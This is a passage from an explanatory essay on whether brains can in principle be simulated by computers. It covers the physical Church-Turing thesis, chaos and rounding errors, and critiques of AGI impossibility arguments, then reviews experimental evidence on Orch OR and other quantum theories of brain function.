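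### The physical Church-Turing thesis

Knowing the physical laws isn't enough if no computer can simulate them. In 1936 Turing and the logician Alonzo Church each proposed a definition of what a person can calculate by applying fixed rules, and the two definitions turned out to be equivalent. They placed no limit on what a physical system might do.

Deutsch restated the Church-Turing thesis as a physical principle that a universal computer working by finite means could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. "Finite means" requires that each step change only a finite part of the machine, that the change depend only on a finite part, and that the rule can be written down in full. Deutsch regards the principle as empirical, like the conservation of energy. Logic doesn't forbid a physical device that solves the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually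 stop. A physical theory might predict that such a device exists, and experimenters could test the theory by running programs the device had classed as never halting. If one of them halted, the theory would be wrong. Deutsch thinks that arithmetic is computable only because the laws of physics happen to permit machines that add and multiply.

In classical physics, a Turing machine does not satisfy Deutsch's principle. Classical quantities such as position vary continuously, so a classical object has more possible states than there are finite descriptions to feed into a machine. The machine can approximate the object to any desired accuracy but cannot simulate it perfectly. Quantum theory removes this problem for systems with a finite number of distinguishable states. Deutsch proved that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any such system that exchanges some heat with its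 surroundings, as all real systems do.

A brain can probably be described completely in a finite number of bits. According to the thermodynamics of black holes, a region with surface area A can have at most exp(A/4ℓ²) distinguishable states, where ℓ is the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres. For a sphere 20 centimetres across, a complete description would need at most about 10⁶⁸ bits. Nobody will ever write down a description that long, because the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms.

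Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak distinguish three versions of the physical Church-Turing thesis in *Zuse's Thesis, Gandy's Thesis, and Penrose's Thesis* (2018). The modest version is that a Turing machine can compute anything a physical system computes. A bolder version is that a Turing machine can simulate every physical system to any required accuracy, whether or not the system computes anything. They count Deutsch's principle among the bold versions because it covers physical systems in general. The boldest version adds that a Turing machine can answer every question about how a physical system behaves, including whether the solar system will remain stable forever. The argument about brains requires only that the second version hold for brains.

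Physicists and mathematicians have found possible counterexamples to all three. In some solutions of Einstein's equations, a computer can run a program for an unlimited time while an observer on a different path waits only an hour. The observer writes down "never halts" and changes the answer only if the computer signals that the program has halted. After an hour, the answer is correct even if the program runs forever. The most realistic designs need a huge, slowly rotating black hole, and physicists disagree about whether even those would work. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards proved that the ordinary wave equation in three dimensions can turn a computable starting state into a non-computable later one. Nobody knows whether a suitable starting state can occur in nature.

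The best-known recent case is the spectral gap, the difference in energy between the lowest state of a material and the next one up. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved that no algorithm can determine, for every model material, whether it has a gap from the forces between its neighbouring atoms. They built the halting problem into those forces. This counts against the boldest claim but doesn't affect the middle one. A computer can simulate any finite piece of the material. It can't, in general, predict what happens as the piece grows without limit, just as it can carry out each step of a program without being able to tell whether the program will ever stop. A brain stays roughly the same size and lasts about eighty years, so this result doesn't rule out simulating one.

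Copeland and colleagues conclude that the middle claim is an open empirical question with no evidence against it so far. They find no evidence for Penrose's view of the brain either, though they take it seriously and think it might even be compatible with present quantum mechanics. Chemists already use computers to approximate the equations for electrons and nuclei, and they get closer to the measured values with more computing time. *Artificial General Intelligence, Noncomputability, and Dynamical Systems* takes the opposite view and describes possible networks of artificial agents that run on non-computable physics. It is motivated by Penrose's argument from Gödel, so it offers little to anyone unconvinced by that argument.

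### Why a quantum computer computes nothing new

A Turing machine can compute anything a quantum computer can, although the quantum computer can be enormously faster at certain jobs. The state of n quantum bits is a list of 2ⁿ numbers, called amplitudes, which determine the probability of each possible result. Each step of the computation changes the list according to a fixed rule. Given enough memory and time, an ordinary computer can store the list, apply the rule, calculate the probabilities to any accuracy, and then pick a result at random with those probabilities.

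The list of amplitudes quickly becomes too long to store, because each extra quantum bit doubles it. Thirty quantum bits need about a billion amplitudes, which take up some 17 gigabytes. Three hundred would need about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A Turing machine has unlimited memory and time, so the length of the list doesn't affect what it can compute. Deutsch showed that his quantum computer can calculate exactly the same functions of whole numbers as a Turing machine.

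He also gave an early example of a quantum advantage. In it, a program takes a day to analyse the stock market under each of two assumptions, and the right investment for tomorrow depends only on whether the two analyses agree. An ordinary computer needs two days, so its answer comes too late. A quantum computer can run both analyses at once in superposition, then measure whether they agree without revealing either result. The measurement works half the time, and the user can tell when it fails. The average wait for an answer is still two days, but the investor gets the answer in time on half of the days, on average. Later quantum algorithms offer much larger speedups. For example, Peter Shor's 1994 method for factoring large numbers is exponentially faster than the best ordinary method known at the time.

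### Possible, but when and at what cost?

A proof that some program could match a brain would not establish when anyone will write it or what it will cost to run. The physical argument guarantees a program that follows every electron and nucleus, which is a hopelessly impractical way to build AGI. A brain contains roughly 10²⁶ atoms, and the number of amplitudes the program must track grows exponentially with the number of particles. According to *Quantum field theories with many fields* (2026), computers will never be big enough to work out the behaviour of large objects from that of their atoms, falling short by "orders of orders of magnitude".

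Physicists avoid this problem by using a coarser description. To predict a snooker shot, for example, they track 22 balls rather than 10²³ or so particles. A brain may also have a coarser description that is good enough, perhaps in terms of nerve cells and their connections, but knowing the laws of physics isn't enough to identify it. AI companies mostly avoid the problem by training programs to do tasks rather than to copy a brain.

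Mathematics offers an even more extreme example of something well defined but impractical to compute. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes an ideal agent, AIXI, that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience so far, gives more weight to simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Hutter argues that no unbiased agent could be more intelligent. AIXI is not computable, so he also designed a version limited to programs of length at most l and running time at most t. Its computing time grows in proportion to t × 2ˡ. If l is 1,000 bits, about two lines of text, 2ˡ is roughly 10³⁰¹.

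Deutsch is certain that AGI is possible but deeply sceptical about its arrival. In his 2012 essay *Creative blocks*, which the Oxford Martin School republished under a different title, he wrote that AGI must be possible because computation is universal, but that the field had made no progress in six decades. He thinks the field is missing an idea, because nobody knows how people create new explanations. Programmers, he wrote, can't specify this ability in the way they specify everything else a program should do. In one of his talks, according to an undated summary from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, he called AGI inevitable but very hard, and denied that progress in AI is progress towards it.

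Accepting the argument from physics that AGI is possible gives no reason to accept Deutsch's pessimism, which rests on a theory of creativity. His point about specification also looks weaker than it did in 2012. The developers of a large neural network don't specify most of what it learns to do. They choose a training method and find out afterwards what the network has learned. Deutsch could answer that the training target is itself a specification, and that nobody has yet devised a target that describes creating an explanation. If he is right, AGI requires a discovery about thinking, not a new law of nature, and that discovery could come next year or next century.

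### Chaos and rounding errors

Some critics dispute the third premise. They accept that brains obey known laws but doubt that digital computers can accurately simulate brain activity, because it varies continuously and computers round numbers off. In a chaotic system, where tiny differences grow quickly, rounding might make the result wrong.

Boghosian, Coveney and Wang (2019), in *A New Pathology in the Simulation of Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, studied about the simplest chaotic system there is. Take a number x between 0 and 1, double it, and drop the whole-number part if there is one. Then repeat. Mathematicians write this as x → 2x mod 1. In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, and the digit that crosses the point disappears. Here is what happens to a number stored with four binary digits:

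| Step | Binary | Decimal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1011 | 0.6875 |
| 1 | 0.0110 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.1100 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.1000 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.0000 | 0 |

Each doubling discards a digit at the front and adds a zero at the back. Once the original digits have gone, x stays at zero forever. This takes about 23 steps for standard single-precision numbers, which store 23 digits, and about 52 steps for double-precision numbers. Starting from 1/3, the true system instead alternates between 1/3 and 2/3 forever. From almost any starting point, its values spread evenly over the whole range and have a long-run average of 1/2, whereas the computer's long-run average is 0.

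That error is obvious, but other multipliers produce subtler ones. Boghosian and colleagues calculated what an ideal single-precision simulation would produce if it ran forever from every possible starting point. With a multiplier of 3/2, every run would end in one of only ten repeating cycles, the longest with 11,050 steps, whereas the true system has infinitely many cycles. Some of the resulting averages were wrong by about 7.5%, and for a multiplier of 4/3 the error reached 14%. Extra digits are unlikely to fix this, because no fixed number of binary digits can represent 1/3 exactly. People often defend such simulations by citing a theorem that the computed path always stays close to some true path. Boghosian and colleagues reply that this true path may be very untypical. For example, the path that falls to zero is a true path, but its starting point almost never occurs.

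Coveney told Tufts Now (2019) that chaotic systems are "richer than any digital computer can capture". Highfield, who has written books with Coveney, applies the result to minds in *Digital machines can't even simulate simple chaos faithfully* (2026). He asks why anyone should assume that a digital machine can reproduce a living brain if it can't manage repeated doubling. He mainly argues against the belief that running the right algorithm would make a computer conscious, but the same worry could apply to what computers can do.

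The result is correct, but it concerns computers that keep a fixed number of digits. A Turing machine can use as many as it needs. To follow the doubling rule for n steps and finish with k correct binary digits, it should start with n + k digits. A billion steps would take about 125 megabytes, which a phone can hold. A program can also store 1/3 as a fraction and alternate between 1/3 and 2/3 indefinitely. So the doubling rule is computable, although the standard number format is poorly suited to computing it.

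Nobody could measure a living brain to a billion digits, but whether that matters depends on what the program is for. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (Aaronson, 2013) distinguishes simulating a particular brain from simulating some brain-like thing that could pass for a person in conversation. Chaos is a serious obstacle to the first, because a tiny error in the starting state could spoil a prediction of what a particular person will say an hour from now. Only the second matters for AGI. When the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a weather simulation in 1961 from slightly rounded numbers, he got different but still realistic weather. Similarly, a rounded simulation of a thinker might have different thoughts from the original and be just as good at algebra.

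Turing made a similar point in 1950. He agreed that a digital machine differs from a continuous one, but thought a questioner in his imitation game couldn't exploit the difference. His example was an analogue machine that gives slightly unreliable values for π. A digital computer could imitate it by choosing at random among answers such as 3.13, 3.14 and 3.15, with suitable probabilities.

In the examples of Boghosian and colleagues, even the typical behaviour comes out wrong, but their system has no noise, and every brain has plenty. A little noise in the last digit is enough to correct the worst of these examples. Suppose the computer keeps 23 binary digits and, at each doubling, fills the empty last place with a random digit instead of a zero. After 23 steps all the digits are random, every storable value is equally likely, and the long-run average is 1/2 − 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.49999994, almost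 exactly the correct value of 1/2.

The voltage across a nerve cell's membrane varies over a range of about 100 millivolts. With 23 binary digits, a computer can record it in steps of about 12 nanovolts. The random thermal motion of charged particles changes the voltage of a typical small cell by several microvolts, hundreds of times as much, and the random opening and closing of channels in the membrane adds more noise. A person's ability to follow an argument therefore can't depend on the twentieth binary digit of a voltage, because thermal noise constantly changes that digit.

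None of this proves that a noisy simulation of a brain would have the right statistics. Mathematicians have shown that small amounts of noise barely change the averages of some classes of chaotic system, but nobody has shown this for a realistic model of the brain. There is some practical evidence for it, though. Aaronson notes that weather forecasters using digital computers arguably give well-calibrated probabilities despite chaos. AI developers also routinely run large language models on numbers with 16 binary digits or fewer, so the models' abilities don't depend on fine precision.

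### Brain waves as an analogue computer

Highfield also cites a 2026 theory by Earl Miller, Scott Brincat and Jefferson Roy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that the brain thinks by analogue computation, using waves of electrical activity that travel across its outer layer, the cortex. As MIT's Picower Institute describes the theory, connections between nerve cells store memories and goals, and the waves select which of them are active at any moment. Rewiring connections is too slow to do this. Many cells also belong to several networks at once, so something has to assign them quickly to one or another. Slower waves, in the alpha and beta bands, control where and when faster gamma waves can carry information from the senses.

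The computation would happen where waves meet. If two waves have heights a and b, their sum can take any value from −(a + b) to a + b, depending on how the peaks line up. In a November 2025 lecture, also reported by the Picower Institute, Miller contrasted this smooth range of values with the separate bits of a digital machine. The theory has some experimental support. Miller's laboratory has found that the waves' electric fields can influence the firing of cells, and his work with the anaesthetist Emery Brown showed that three drugs that cause unconsciousness through different chemical actions disrupt the waves in similar ways. But Miller says the next step is to look for direct evidence of analogue computation.

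Brain waves are electrical activity in salty water, which known physics covers, and a digital machine can represent them well. A signal with no frequencies above 100 hertz, roughly the top of the gamma band, is fully determined by a little over 200 measurements a second. If noise blurs each measurement by 1% of its range, only about 100 values can be distinguished, so seven bits are enough to record each measurement. Neuroscientists already simulate such waves on digital computers. *Realistic coupling enables flexible macroscopic traveling waves in the mouse cortex* describes models at several scales, from small patches of tissue upwards.

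An analogue device could compute something a Turing machine can't only if it used infinitely many digits of some quantity. Deutsch mentions that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed how the answers to undecidable mathematical questions might be encoded in the digits of a single physical constant, so that anyone who could read enough digits could look the answers up. In a warm brain, noise hides all but the first few digits of any voltage, so waves don't let the brain compute more than a Turing machine can.

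### Systems that nobody can write down

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that AGI is mathematically impossible, and their argument doesn't rely on unknown physics. They maintain that human intelligence is an ability of a complex system, the brain and nervous system, and that nobody can model such systems well enough to run them on a computer. A complex system in their sense constantly takes in energy, changes its own parts and the ways they interact, and behaves differently in different surroundings, so equations that fit it now may not fit it later. They think machine learning can't solve this problem because it relies on examples that are representative of what comes later, and a system that keeps changing doesn't supply them.

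Landgrebe and Smith are right that neuroscientists can't write down equations that predict a person's behaviour, and may never be able to. But that is a limit on what scientists can discover and calculate. To establish mathematical impossibility, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that no program with the right behaviour exists, including programs that nobody designed by modelling a brain. Chess programs, for example, beat grandmasters without containing a model of a grandmaster.

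The objection to machine learning would also apply to people, who learn from a limited past in a changing world too. A doctor trained in 2010 had no examples from the 2020 pandemic to learn from, but more or less coped with it. Landgrebe and Smith might reply that people adapt in ways that no trained program can, but they would need evidence about programs to support that. Their prediction that machines would not master human language has fared badly. Even Highfield, who is skeptical of machine minds, writes that language models appear to have easily passed Turing's imitation game.

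Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman make a related case from biology in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022). They start from affordances, the opportunities that an object offers to a creature with a goal. An engine block is made to drive a car, but it can also serve as a tractor chassis, a paperweight or something to crack coconuts on. Nobody can list all its uses in advance, because they depend on what else is around and what someone wants. An algorithm, they argue, works only with the categories its designers gave it. They conclude that algorithms, unlike organisms, can't find and exploit new uses, so AI research that relies on algorithms can't achieve AGI.

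A program doesn't need a finished list to find new items, even though nobody can write a full list of uses. A simple program can keep producing new prime numbers for ever without its author having thought of any of them. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman would say that uses, unlike primes, don't follow a rule. But when a person sees that an engine block could open a coconut, something physical happens in that person's brain. If the laws behind it are known and computable, a computer could in principle simulate the person, the engine block and the coconut together, and the simulated person would have the same idea. To rebut this, the three would have to deny that the laws are known or that they are computable, and the impossibility of listing uses is no reason to deny either.

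They also hold that organisms have their own goals because they must keep themselves alive, while a machine is given its goals from outside. That difference may be important, and it may bear on whether a machine cares about anything, but it doesn't show that a machine must overlook new ways to reach a goal it was given. Engineers could test this with a robot that has to open a coconut in a room containing an engine block, as long as nothing in its programming or training links the two. If robots kept failing at such tasks while people found them easy, that would be real evidence for Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman's view.

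## Experiments on quantum effects in the brain

Collider experiments provide almost no evidence about Penrose's idea that a large enough mass can't stay in two places at once, so finding out whether thinking depends on such a process requires looking for it in brains. Some laboratories have tested parts of Orch OR, the theory Penrose and Hameroff have developed since the mid-1990s. Others have tested proposals that need only textbook quantum mechanics. Of these theories, only Orch OR involves new physics, so only it could put human abilities beyond computers in principle.

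### How Orch OR is meant to work

Microtubules are hollow tubes, about 24 nanometres across, that stiffen cells and act as tracks for moving materials around inside them. Thirteen columns of a protein called tubulin form the wall. Sergi, Messina and colleagues (2025), in *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction*, support the theory and want to make it more exact. With some details from Penrose and Hameroff's other collaborators, it runs roughly as follows:

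1. A tubulin molecule can take more than one shape. Electrons in oily pockets inside it influence which shape it takes, and since electrons obey quantum mechanics, the molecule can be in a superposition of two shapes.
2. Many tubulins become entangled, meaning that they share one quantum state and none of them has a separate state of its own. The entanglement spreads along microtubules and from one nerve cell to another.
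3. Each shape puts the molecule's mass in a slightly different place. In Einstein's theory mass curves spacetime, so the superposition also contains two slightly different spacetimes, which Penrose considers unstable. It collapses into one of them after a time t = ħ/E_G, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π and E_G is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass.
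4. Until the collapse, ordinary processes in the cell, such as signals at synapses and waves of calcium, tune the superposition. This is the "orchestration". Collapses happen throughout nature, but without orchestration they amount only to disconnected flickers of "proto-consciousness".
5. An orchestrated collapse is a moment of conscious experience. It leaves the tubulins in definite shapes, which affect when the nerve cell fires. Penrose thinks that the outcome is neither random nor computable.

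Only the last claim in step 5 would limit what computers can do, since a computer can imitate random outcomes.

Penrose and Hameroff at first set t at 25 milliseconds, to match the 40-hertz gamma rhythm that often accompanies consciousness. The energy is then

E_G = ħ/t = (1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds) / (0.025 seconds) ≈ 4 × 10⁻³³ joules.

The number of tubulins needed for a collapse after 25 milliseconds depends on how much energy each one contributes. Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński calculate in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules* that a billion superposed tubulins would collapse after 500 milliseconds, which implies that each contributes about 2 × 10⁻⁴³ joules. Dividing the energy required by this amount gives 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins, the same number that Ma and Wang (2026) report in *Quantum theories of consciousness*. This is a tiny share of the roughly 10¹⁹ tubulins in a human brain.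 By the same calculation, a single tubulin would take about 16 years to collapse.

Since 2014 the theory has also allowed much faster collapses, ten million a second. A superposition would then need to last only 10⁻⁷ seconds, but would have to involve about 10¹⁵ tubulins, because a shorter time requires a larger energy. Thoughts and perceptions are much slower, taking a few tenths of a second, so Hameroff and Penrose suggest that microtubules vibrating at slightly different frequencies produce slow beats, as two slightly mistuned strings do.

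Much of this has yet to be worked out. Sergi and colleagues say that nobody has yet proved that neurons are entangled, and they found no theoretical study of how synapses or calcium would orchestrate events in a microtubule. Physicists have searched for radiation that some kinds of gravity-related collapse would emit, but the biological steps need separate evidence whatever the physicists find.

### How long could a superposition last?

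The energy E_G in the 25-millisecond case is about a trillionth of the typical thermal energy of one molecule at body temperature. Unless something isolates the tubulins extremely well, their surroundings will destroy the superposition long before gravity can, through a process called decoherence. The force on a passing ion depends slightly on the tubulin's shape, so the ion's later motion carries a record of that shape, and the two possibilities stop behaving as one quantum state.

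The physicist Tegmark (2000), in *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes*, estimated how quickly this happens. He began with a nerve cell that is both firing and at rest. About a million sodium ions would have to be on both sides of its membrane at once, and collisions would end that superposition in 10⁻²⁰ seconds. Hagan and colleagues accept that such states are unlikely and say that Orch OR doesn't use them. For microtubules Tegmark considered a kink, a disturbance in the electrical polarisation that travels along the tube, and supposed that it was in two places at once. The superposition survives for about

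τ ≈ a³√(mkT) / (N g q² s),

where a is the distance to the nearest ion outside, m is the ion's mass, kT is the thermal energy, N is the number of elementary charges in the kink (about a thousand), q is one such charge, g is the constant in Coulomb's law of electric force, and s is the distance between the kink's two positions. Tegmark took s to be at least the width of the tube, 24 nanometres, and got 10⁻¹³ seconds. Speech, thought and movement take between a hundredth of a second and a second.

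Hagan and colleagues reply that nobody had proposed that model. In Orch OR, the nucleus of each atom in the tubulin separates from itself by only about its own diameter, a few femtometres, which is about ten million times less than 24 nanometres. Since the separation, s, is in the denominator, that change alone makes the calculated lifetime of the superposition about ten million times longer. They also treat tubulin as an electric dipole, with its positive and negative charges slightly apart, and allow for the way water weakens electric forces. To reach the times Orch OR originally needed, they further assume that a gel of the protein actin surrounds the microtubules, orders the water and keeps stray ions about ten times farther away.

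| Case | Time in seconds |
|---|---|
| Tegmark's estimate for a kink in a microtubule | 10⁻¹³ |
| Hagan and colleagues' estimate for tubulin | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| The same, with actin gel and ordered water | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| Needed for 40 collapses a second | 2.5 × 10⁻² |
| Needed for ten million collapses a second | 10⁻⁷ |

Some reviews misstate these figures. Ma and Wang, for example, give Tegmark's separation as 10⁻¹⁸ metres and the recalculated time as 10⁻¹⁶ seconds, which would make the recalculation worse for Orch OR than Tegmark's original estimate.

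The value of s matters most, and choosing such a small one raises a problem. Hagan and colleagues assume elsewhere in the same paper that when tubulin changes shape, its mass moves by about a tenth of the radius of one of its halves, or roughly 0.2 nanometres. If the two shapes in the superposition differ by that much, then by their formula the superposition lasts between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁹ seconds. If the shapes differ by only a few femtometres, it lasts longer, but heat moves a protein's atoms thousands of times further than that, so it is hard to see how the cell could respond to the difference.

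Their estimate also uses the dipole of a single tubulin, whereas a conscious moment would involve 2 × 10¹⁰. If the superposition is between all of these being in one arrangement and all being in another, an ion near any of them can destroy it. In Tegmark's method, each tubulin multiplies the coherence by exp(−t²/2τ²), where τ is the coherence time of one tubulin, so the coherence time of n tubulins is τ/√n. For 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins this is about 140,000 times shorter than for one, which is less than a nanosecond without the gel and less than a microsecond with it. Some entangled states last longer than this one, and Hagan and colleagues suggest that the helical pattern of tubulins might correct errors as quantum computers do, but they have no evidence that it does.

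Tegmark's critics make a better-known objection about temperature. In his formula, the decoherence time τ grows with the square root of T, so superpositions would last longer in hotter surroundings, contrary to all experience with quantum devices. *Quantum Models of Mind* (2004) replies that the critics had considered the wrong temperature range. A formula for ions at 37°C need not hold near absolute zero, so the objection does little to weaken the estimate for a living brain.

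Tegmark's approach also treats the surroundings as being in thermal equilibrium. Wiest (2025), in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, objects that living bodies are not in equilibrium. A laser maintains an ordered quantum state at room temperature because a power supply keeps pumping energy into it, and the cell's metabolism might in principle do the same for microtubules. But Wiest also cites a later study of such pumped systems that found the brain too cold for the effect, though he notes that it modelled chains of molecules rather than tubes.

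Dewan (2026), in *Finite-Memory Extension of Tegmark's Decoherence Bound in Biological Media*, notes that coherence decays exponentially, over a time τ, if each disturbance from the surroundings is independent of the one before. If disturbances stay correlated for a time τ_c longer than τ, the decay starts more slowly, and the superposition lasts for about √(τ × τ_c). The gain is modest because of the square root. With Tegmark's τ of 10⁻¹³ seconds, correlations lasting a microsecond would give 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ seconds, and they would have to last about 200 years to give 25 milliseconds. This correction may not apply to microtubules, because Tegmark's calculation for them, unlike the one for collisions, already includes the slow start.

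All these figures come from calculations. Ma and Wang cite experiments in which a quantum state in a microtubule lasted 10⁻⁸ seconds, but those experiments used light, and a molecule can stay excited long after it has lost the phase relations that make a superposition. Echternach, an independent researcher who thinks quantum coherence in microtubules is plausible, still argues in *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* (2026) that someone needs to measure directly how long it lasts.

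### Ultraviolet light in microtubules

The clearest laboratory results concern tryptophan, an amino acid in tubulin that absorbs ultraviolet light and soon re-emits some of the energy. In *Electronic Energy Migration in Microtubules* (2023), Kalra, Benny and colleagues, including Penrose and Hameroff, studied how far the energy travels before it is re-emitted. They assembled microtubules from pig-brain tubulin and attached a dye that takes up nearby energy to some of the tubulin. The more dye there was, the sooner the tryptophan stopped glowing. From the size of this effect, they calculated that energy spreads over 6.6 nanometres, roughly the width of one tubulin unit. The usual theory, in which energy hops from molecule to molecule, predicted at most 1.5 nanometres.

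Two anaesthetics shortened the distance, etomidate by 15% to 5.6 nanometres and isoflurane by 12% to 5.8 nanometres. Supporters of Orch OR often cite this as evidence that anaesthetics damp quantum effects in microtubules.

But ordinary chemistry may explain both findings. The hopping calculation treats each molecule as a point-like dipole, which becomes inaccurate when molecules are very close together, and Kalra and colleagues suggest that overlapping electron clouds may carry energy further. They think the anaesthetics change how the protein screens electric forces. They also found that picrotoxin, a drug that causes convulsions, reduced the transfer of energy to the dye, so the effect isn't limited to drugs that cause unconsciousness. They think living things are unlikely to use tubulin's ability to harvest light.

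Babcock, Montes-Cabrera and colleagues (2024), in *Ultraviolet Superradiance from Mega-Networks of Tryptophan in Biological Architectures*, looked for superradiance, in which many molecules share an excitation and emit light together, faster than any of them would alone. They measured the quantum yield, the percentage of absorbed photons that a substance re-emits. It was 12.4% for free tryptophan, 10.6% for tryptophan in separate tubulin units and 17.6% for tryptophan in complete microtubules. Microtubules scatter a lot of light, and the last figure ranges from 15.7% to 19.5% depending on how one corrects for this.

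Faster emission raises the yield because it leaves less time for energy to escape as heat. But the yield is the emission rate divided by the sum of the emission and loss rates, so it would also rise if the losses slowed down. Distinguishing the two requires measuring how long the glow lasts, which Babcock and colleagues did not do. They think slower losses are unlikely because the yield fell when tryptophan was merely inside tubulin. Even if they are right, superradiance has a close classical counterpart in radio antennas that transmit in step.

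In simulations of a centriole, a barrel of 27 microtubules that helps cells divide, the fastest emission was about 3,600 times as fast as a single tryptophan's. When the simulations included random variation comparable to thermal energy at room temperature, it was only about 20 times as fast. The simulations also contain "dark" states that would take tens of seconds to emit their light, but tryptophan in water also loses energy as heat. At the rate that Babcock and colleagues use, this loss would empty even a dark state in about 0.3 nanoseconds, far less time than a thought takes.

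Both teams studied electrons excited by ultraviolet light in purified protein, over distances far smaller than a cell. Neither tested the kind of state that Orch OR requires, which is a superposition of shapes in billions of tubulins across thousands of neurons, without an external light source. Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group has reported microtubule vibrations in living cultured neurons that affect the cells' electrical activity, which would at least connect microtubules to signalling. Ma and Wang want other laboratories to establish how stable and reproducible these vibrations are. The vibrations also need not be a quantum effect, because classical objects can resonate too.

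### Anaesthetics and a drug that stiffens microtubules

Anaesthetic gases offer a more direct test, because moderate doses remove consciousness but leave much of the body's other activity running. Their potency closely tracks how well they dissolve in olive oil, over several orders of magnitude. Half a dose of one gas plus half a dose of another works like a full dose, even if the two affect a given ion channel (a pore that lets charged atoms into or out of a nerve cell) very differently. Wiest infers that the gases mostly share one target and thinks it is the microtubule. A survey of ion channels found no combination of them that fits the pattern, whereas computer models predict the potency of several gases from how strongly the gases bind to tubulin. Wiest accepts that other targets contribute, since mice without working receptors for the neurotransmitter GABA are somewhat resistant to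 the anaesthetic isoflurane. Ma and Wang point out that the match between potency and quantum effects in microtubules has so far been shown only in computer models.

If isoflurane works partly through microtubules, a drug that stabilises them might interfere with it. Wiest's laboratory at Wellesley College tested this in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* (Khan, Huang and colleagues, 2024). The researchers put eight male rats in a chamber of 4% isoflurane and timed how long each took to lose the righting reflex, the ability to turn over when laid on its back. They repeated this over several sessions, injected the cancer drug epothilone B, and continued testing for up to 22 days. The researchers timing the rats did not know which injections contained the drug.

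After the drug, the rats took an average of 69 seconds longer to lose the reflex (95% confidence interval 37 to 109 seconds, p = 0.0016), and seven of the eight rats took longer. When the team left out eight unusual sessions, the effect remained statistically significant, but the interval dropped to 13 to 43 seconds.

The weakness is that every rat had its drug-free sessions first. Animals can become tolerant to isoflurane, so later sessions might take longer with or without the drug. Khan and colleagues estimated the effect of tolerance from the sessions before the injection and got at most 40 seconds, which they considered too little to explain the result. But four rats tested without the drug also slowed down, by 69 seconds between their early and late sessions (p = 0.009). This took about ten weeks, judging by the number and spacing of the sessions, while the drug-treated rats had only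 about three weeks. But when the four untreated rats resumed after a 41-day break, with sessions every two or three days, their times rose by 4.5 seconds a day, the same rate as in the treated rats after the injection. Tolerance could therefore explain much of the delay, perhaps all of it. A stronger design would assign rats at random to the drug or a placebo and test both groups on the same schedule.

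According to Ma and Wang, a study in mice broadly replicated the effect with other drugs that act on microtubules. The evidence from people is more mixed. Khan and colleagues describe an earlier study of patients having breast cancer surgery, some of whom had received taxanes, chemotherapy drugs that also stabilise microtubules. The patients who had received taxanes had a larger rise in blood pressure at the first incision and needed more opioid painkillers than the others, but their heart rates and the amount of anaesthetic they received were no different. Cancer patients also differ in their illnesses and in the other drugs they take, which makes a specific effect on anaesthesia hard to isolate.

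If better trials confirm the effect, it would be reasonable to conclude that microtubules affect anaesthesia, but this wouldn't require quantum mechanics beyond ordinary chemistry. Neurons use microtubules to carry proteins and transmitters to their synapses, so a drug that stiffens microtubules could change how neurons signal. Wiest rejects this explanation because isoflurane's known effects on synapses don't seem to involve microtubules. But that argument only addresses how isoflurane works by itself, and epothilone B could still alter signalling in some other way that makes a rat harder to put to sleep. Testing the quantum account would require a treatment that changed the quantum state without affecting transport along the microtubules.

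### Nuclear spins and isotopes

Matthew Fisher, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, proposes a quantum process in the brain that would avoid much of the decoherence problem by using atomic nuclei. Many nuclei have spin, a quantum property that makes them act like tiny magnets, and some interact very weakly with the water and ions around them. Fisher chose phosphorus, which cells contain in phosphate. He proposes that phosphate and calcium form clusters called Posner molecules, each with nine calcium ions and six phosphates, in which phosphorus spins could stay entangled for seconds or even minutes. If two neurons took up entangled clusters, chemical events in both could be correlated. The clusters would release calcium in both cells at the same time, and the neurons would then release neurotransmitter together.

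Nobody has directly observed entangled spins in a Posner molecule. Early calculations favoured a highly symmetrical cluster that protects the spins well, but later ones suggest that real clusters are less symmetrical and lose their entanglement much sooner. Fisher's idea does have one great experimental advantage. Isotopes of an element have nearly the same chemistry but may have different nuclear spins, so researchers can swap one for another and see whether the brain notices any difference in effect. Ma and Wang review the results:

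| Isotopes | Result | Explanation without Posner molecules |
|---|---|---|
| Xenon-129 (spin) and xenon-132 (no spin) | Different strengths as anaesthetics | Spin-dependent reactions between radicals |
| Lithium-6 and lithium-7 (different spins) | Different effects on animal behaviour | The difference in mass, or radical reactions |
| Calcium-43 (spin) and calcium-40 (no spin) | No significant difference in anaesthetised mice | None needed |

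The xenon result is the most interesting, because xenon hardly reacts with anything and the two isotopes compared differ in mass by only about 2%. But explaining it doesn't require long-lived entanglement. Chemists have long known that when two radicals (molecules with an unpaired electron) form together, the spins of nearby nuclei can influence how they react. The lithium result is easier to explain by mass, since lithium-6 is about 14% lighter than lithium-7. A test-tube study found that the two lithium isotopes affect the formation of calcium phosphate slightly differently, and attributed this to vibrational energy, which depends on mass.

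The calcium experiment tested Fisher's idea more specifically, since calcium is part of the Posner molecule. Researchers injected a substance that binds calcium into a fluid-filled cavity in the brains of mice, which deepened the anaesthesia. Adding calcium reversed this, and both isotopes worked about equally well. Calcium-43 should have behaved differently if its magnetic nucleus disturbs the phosphorus spins in the molecule. One negative result can't exclude a small difference, but the isotope evidence is weakest for the most specific prediction of Fisher's theory.

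### A signal in step with the heartbeat

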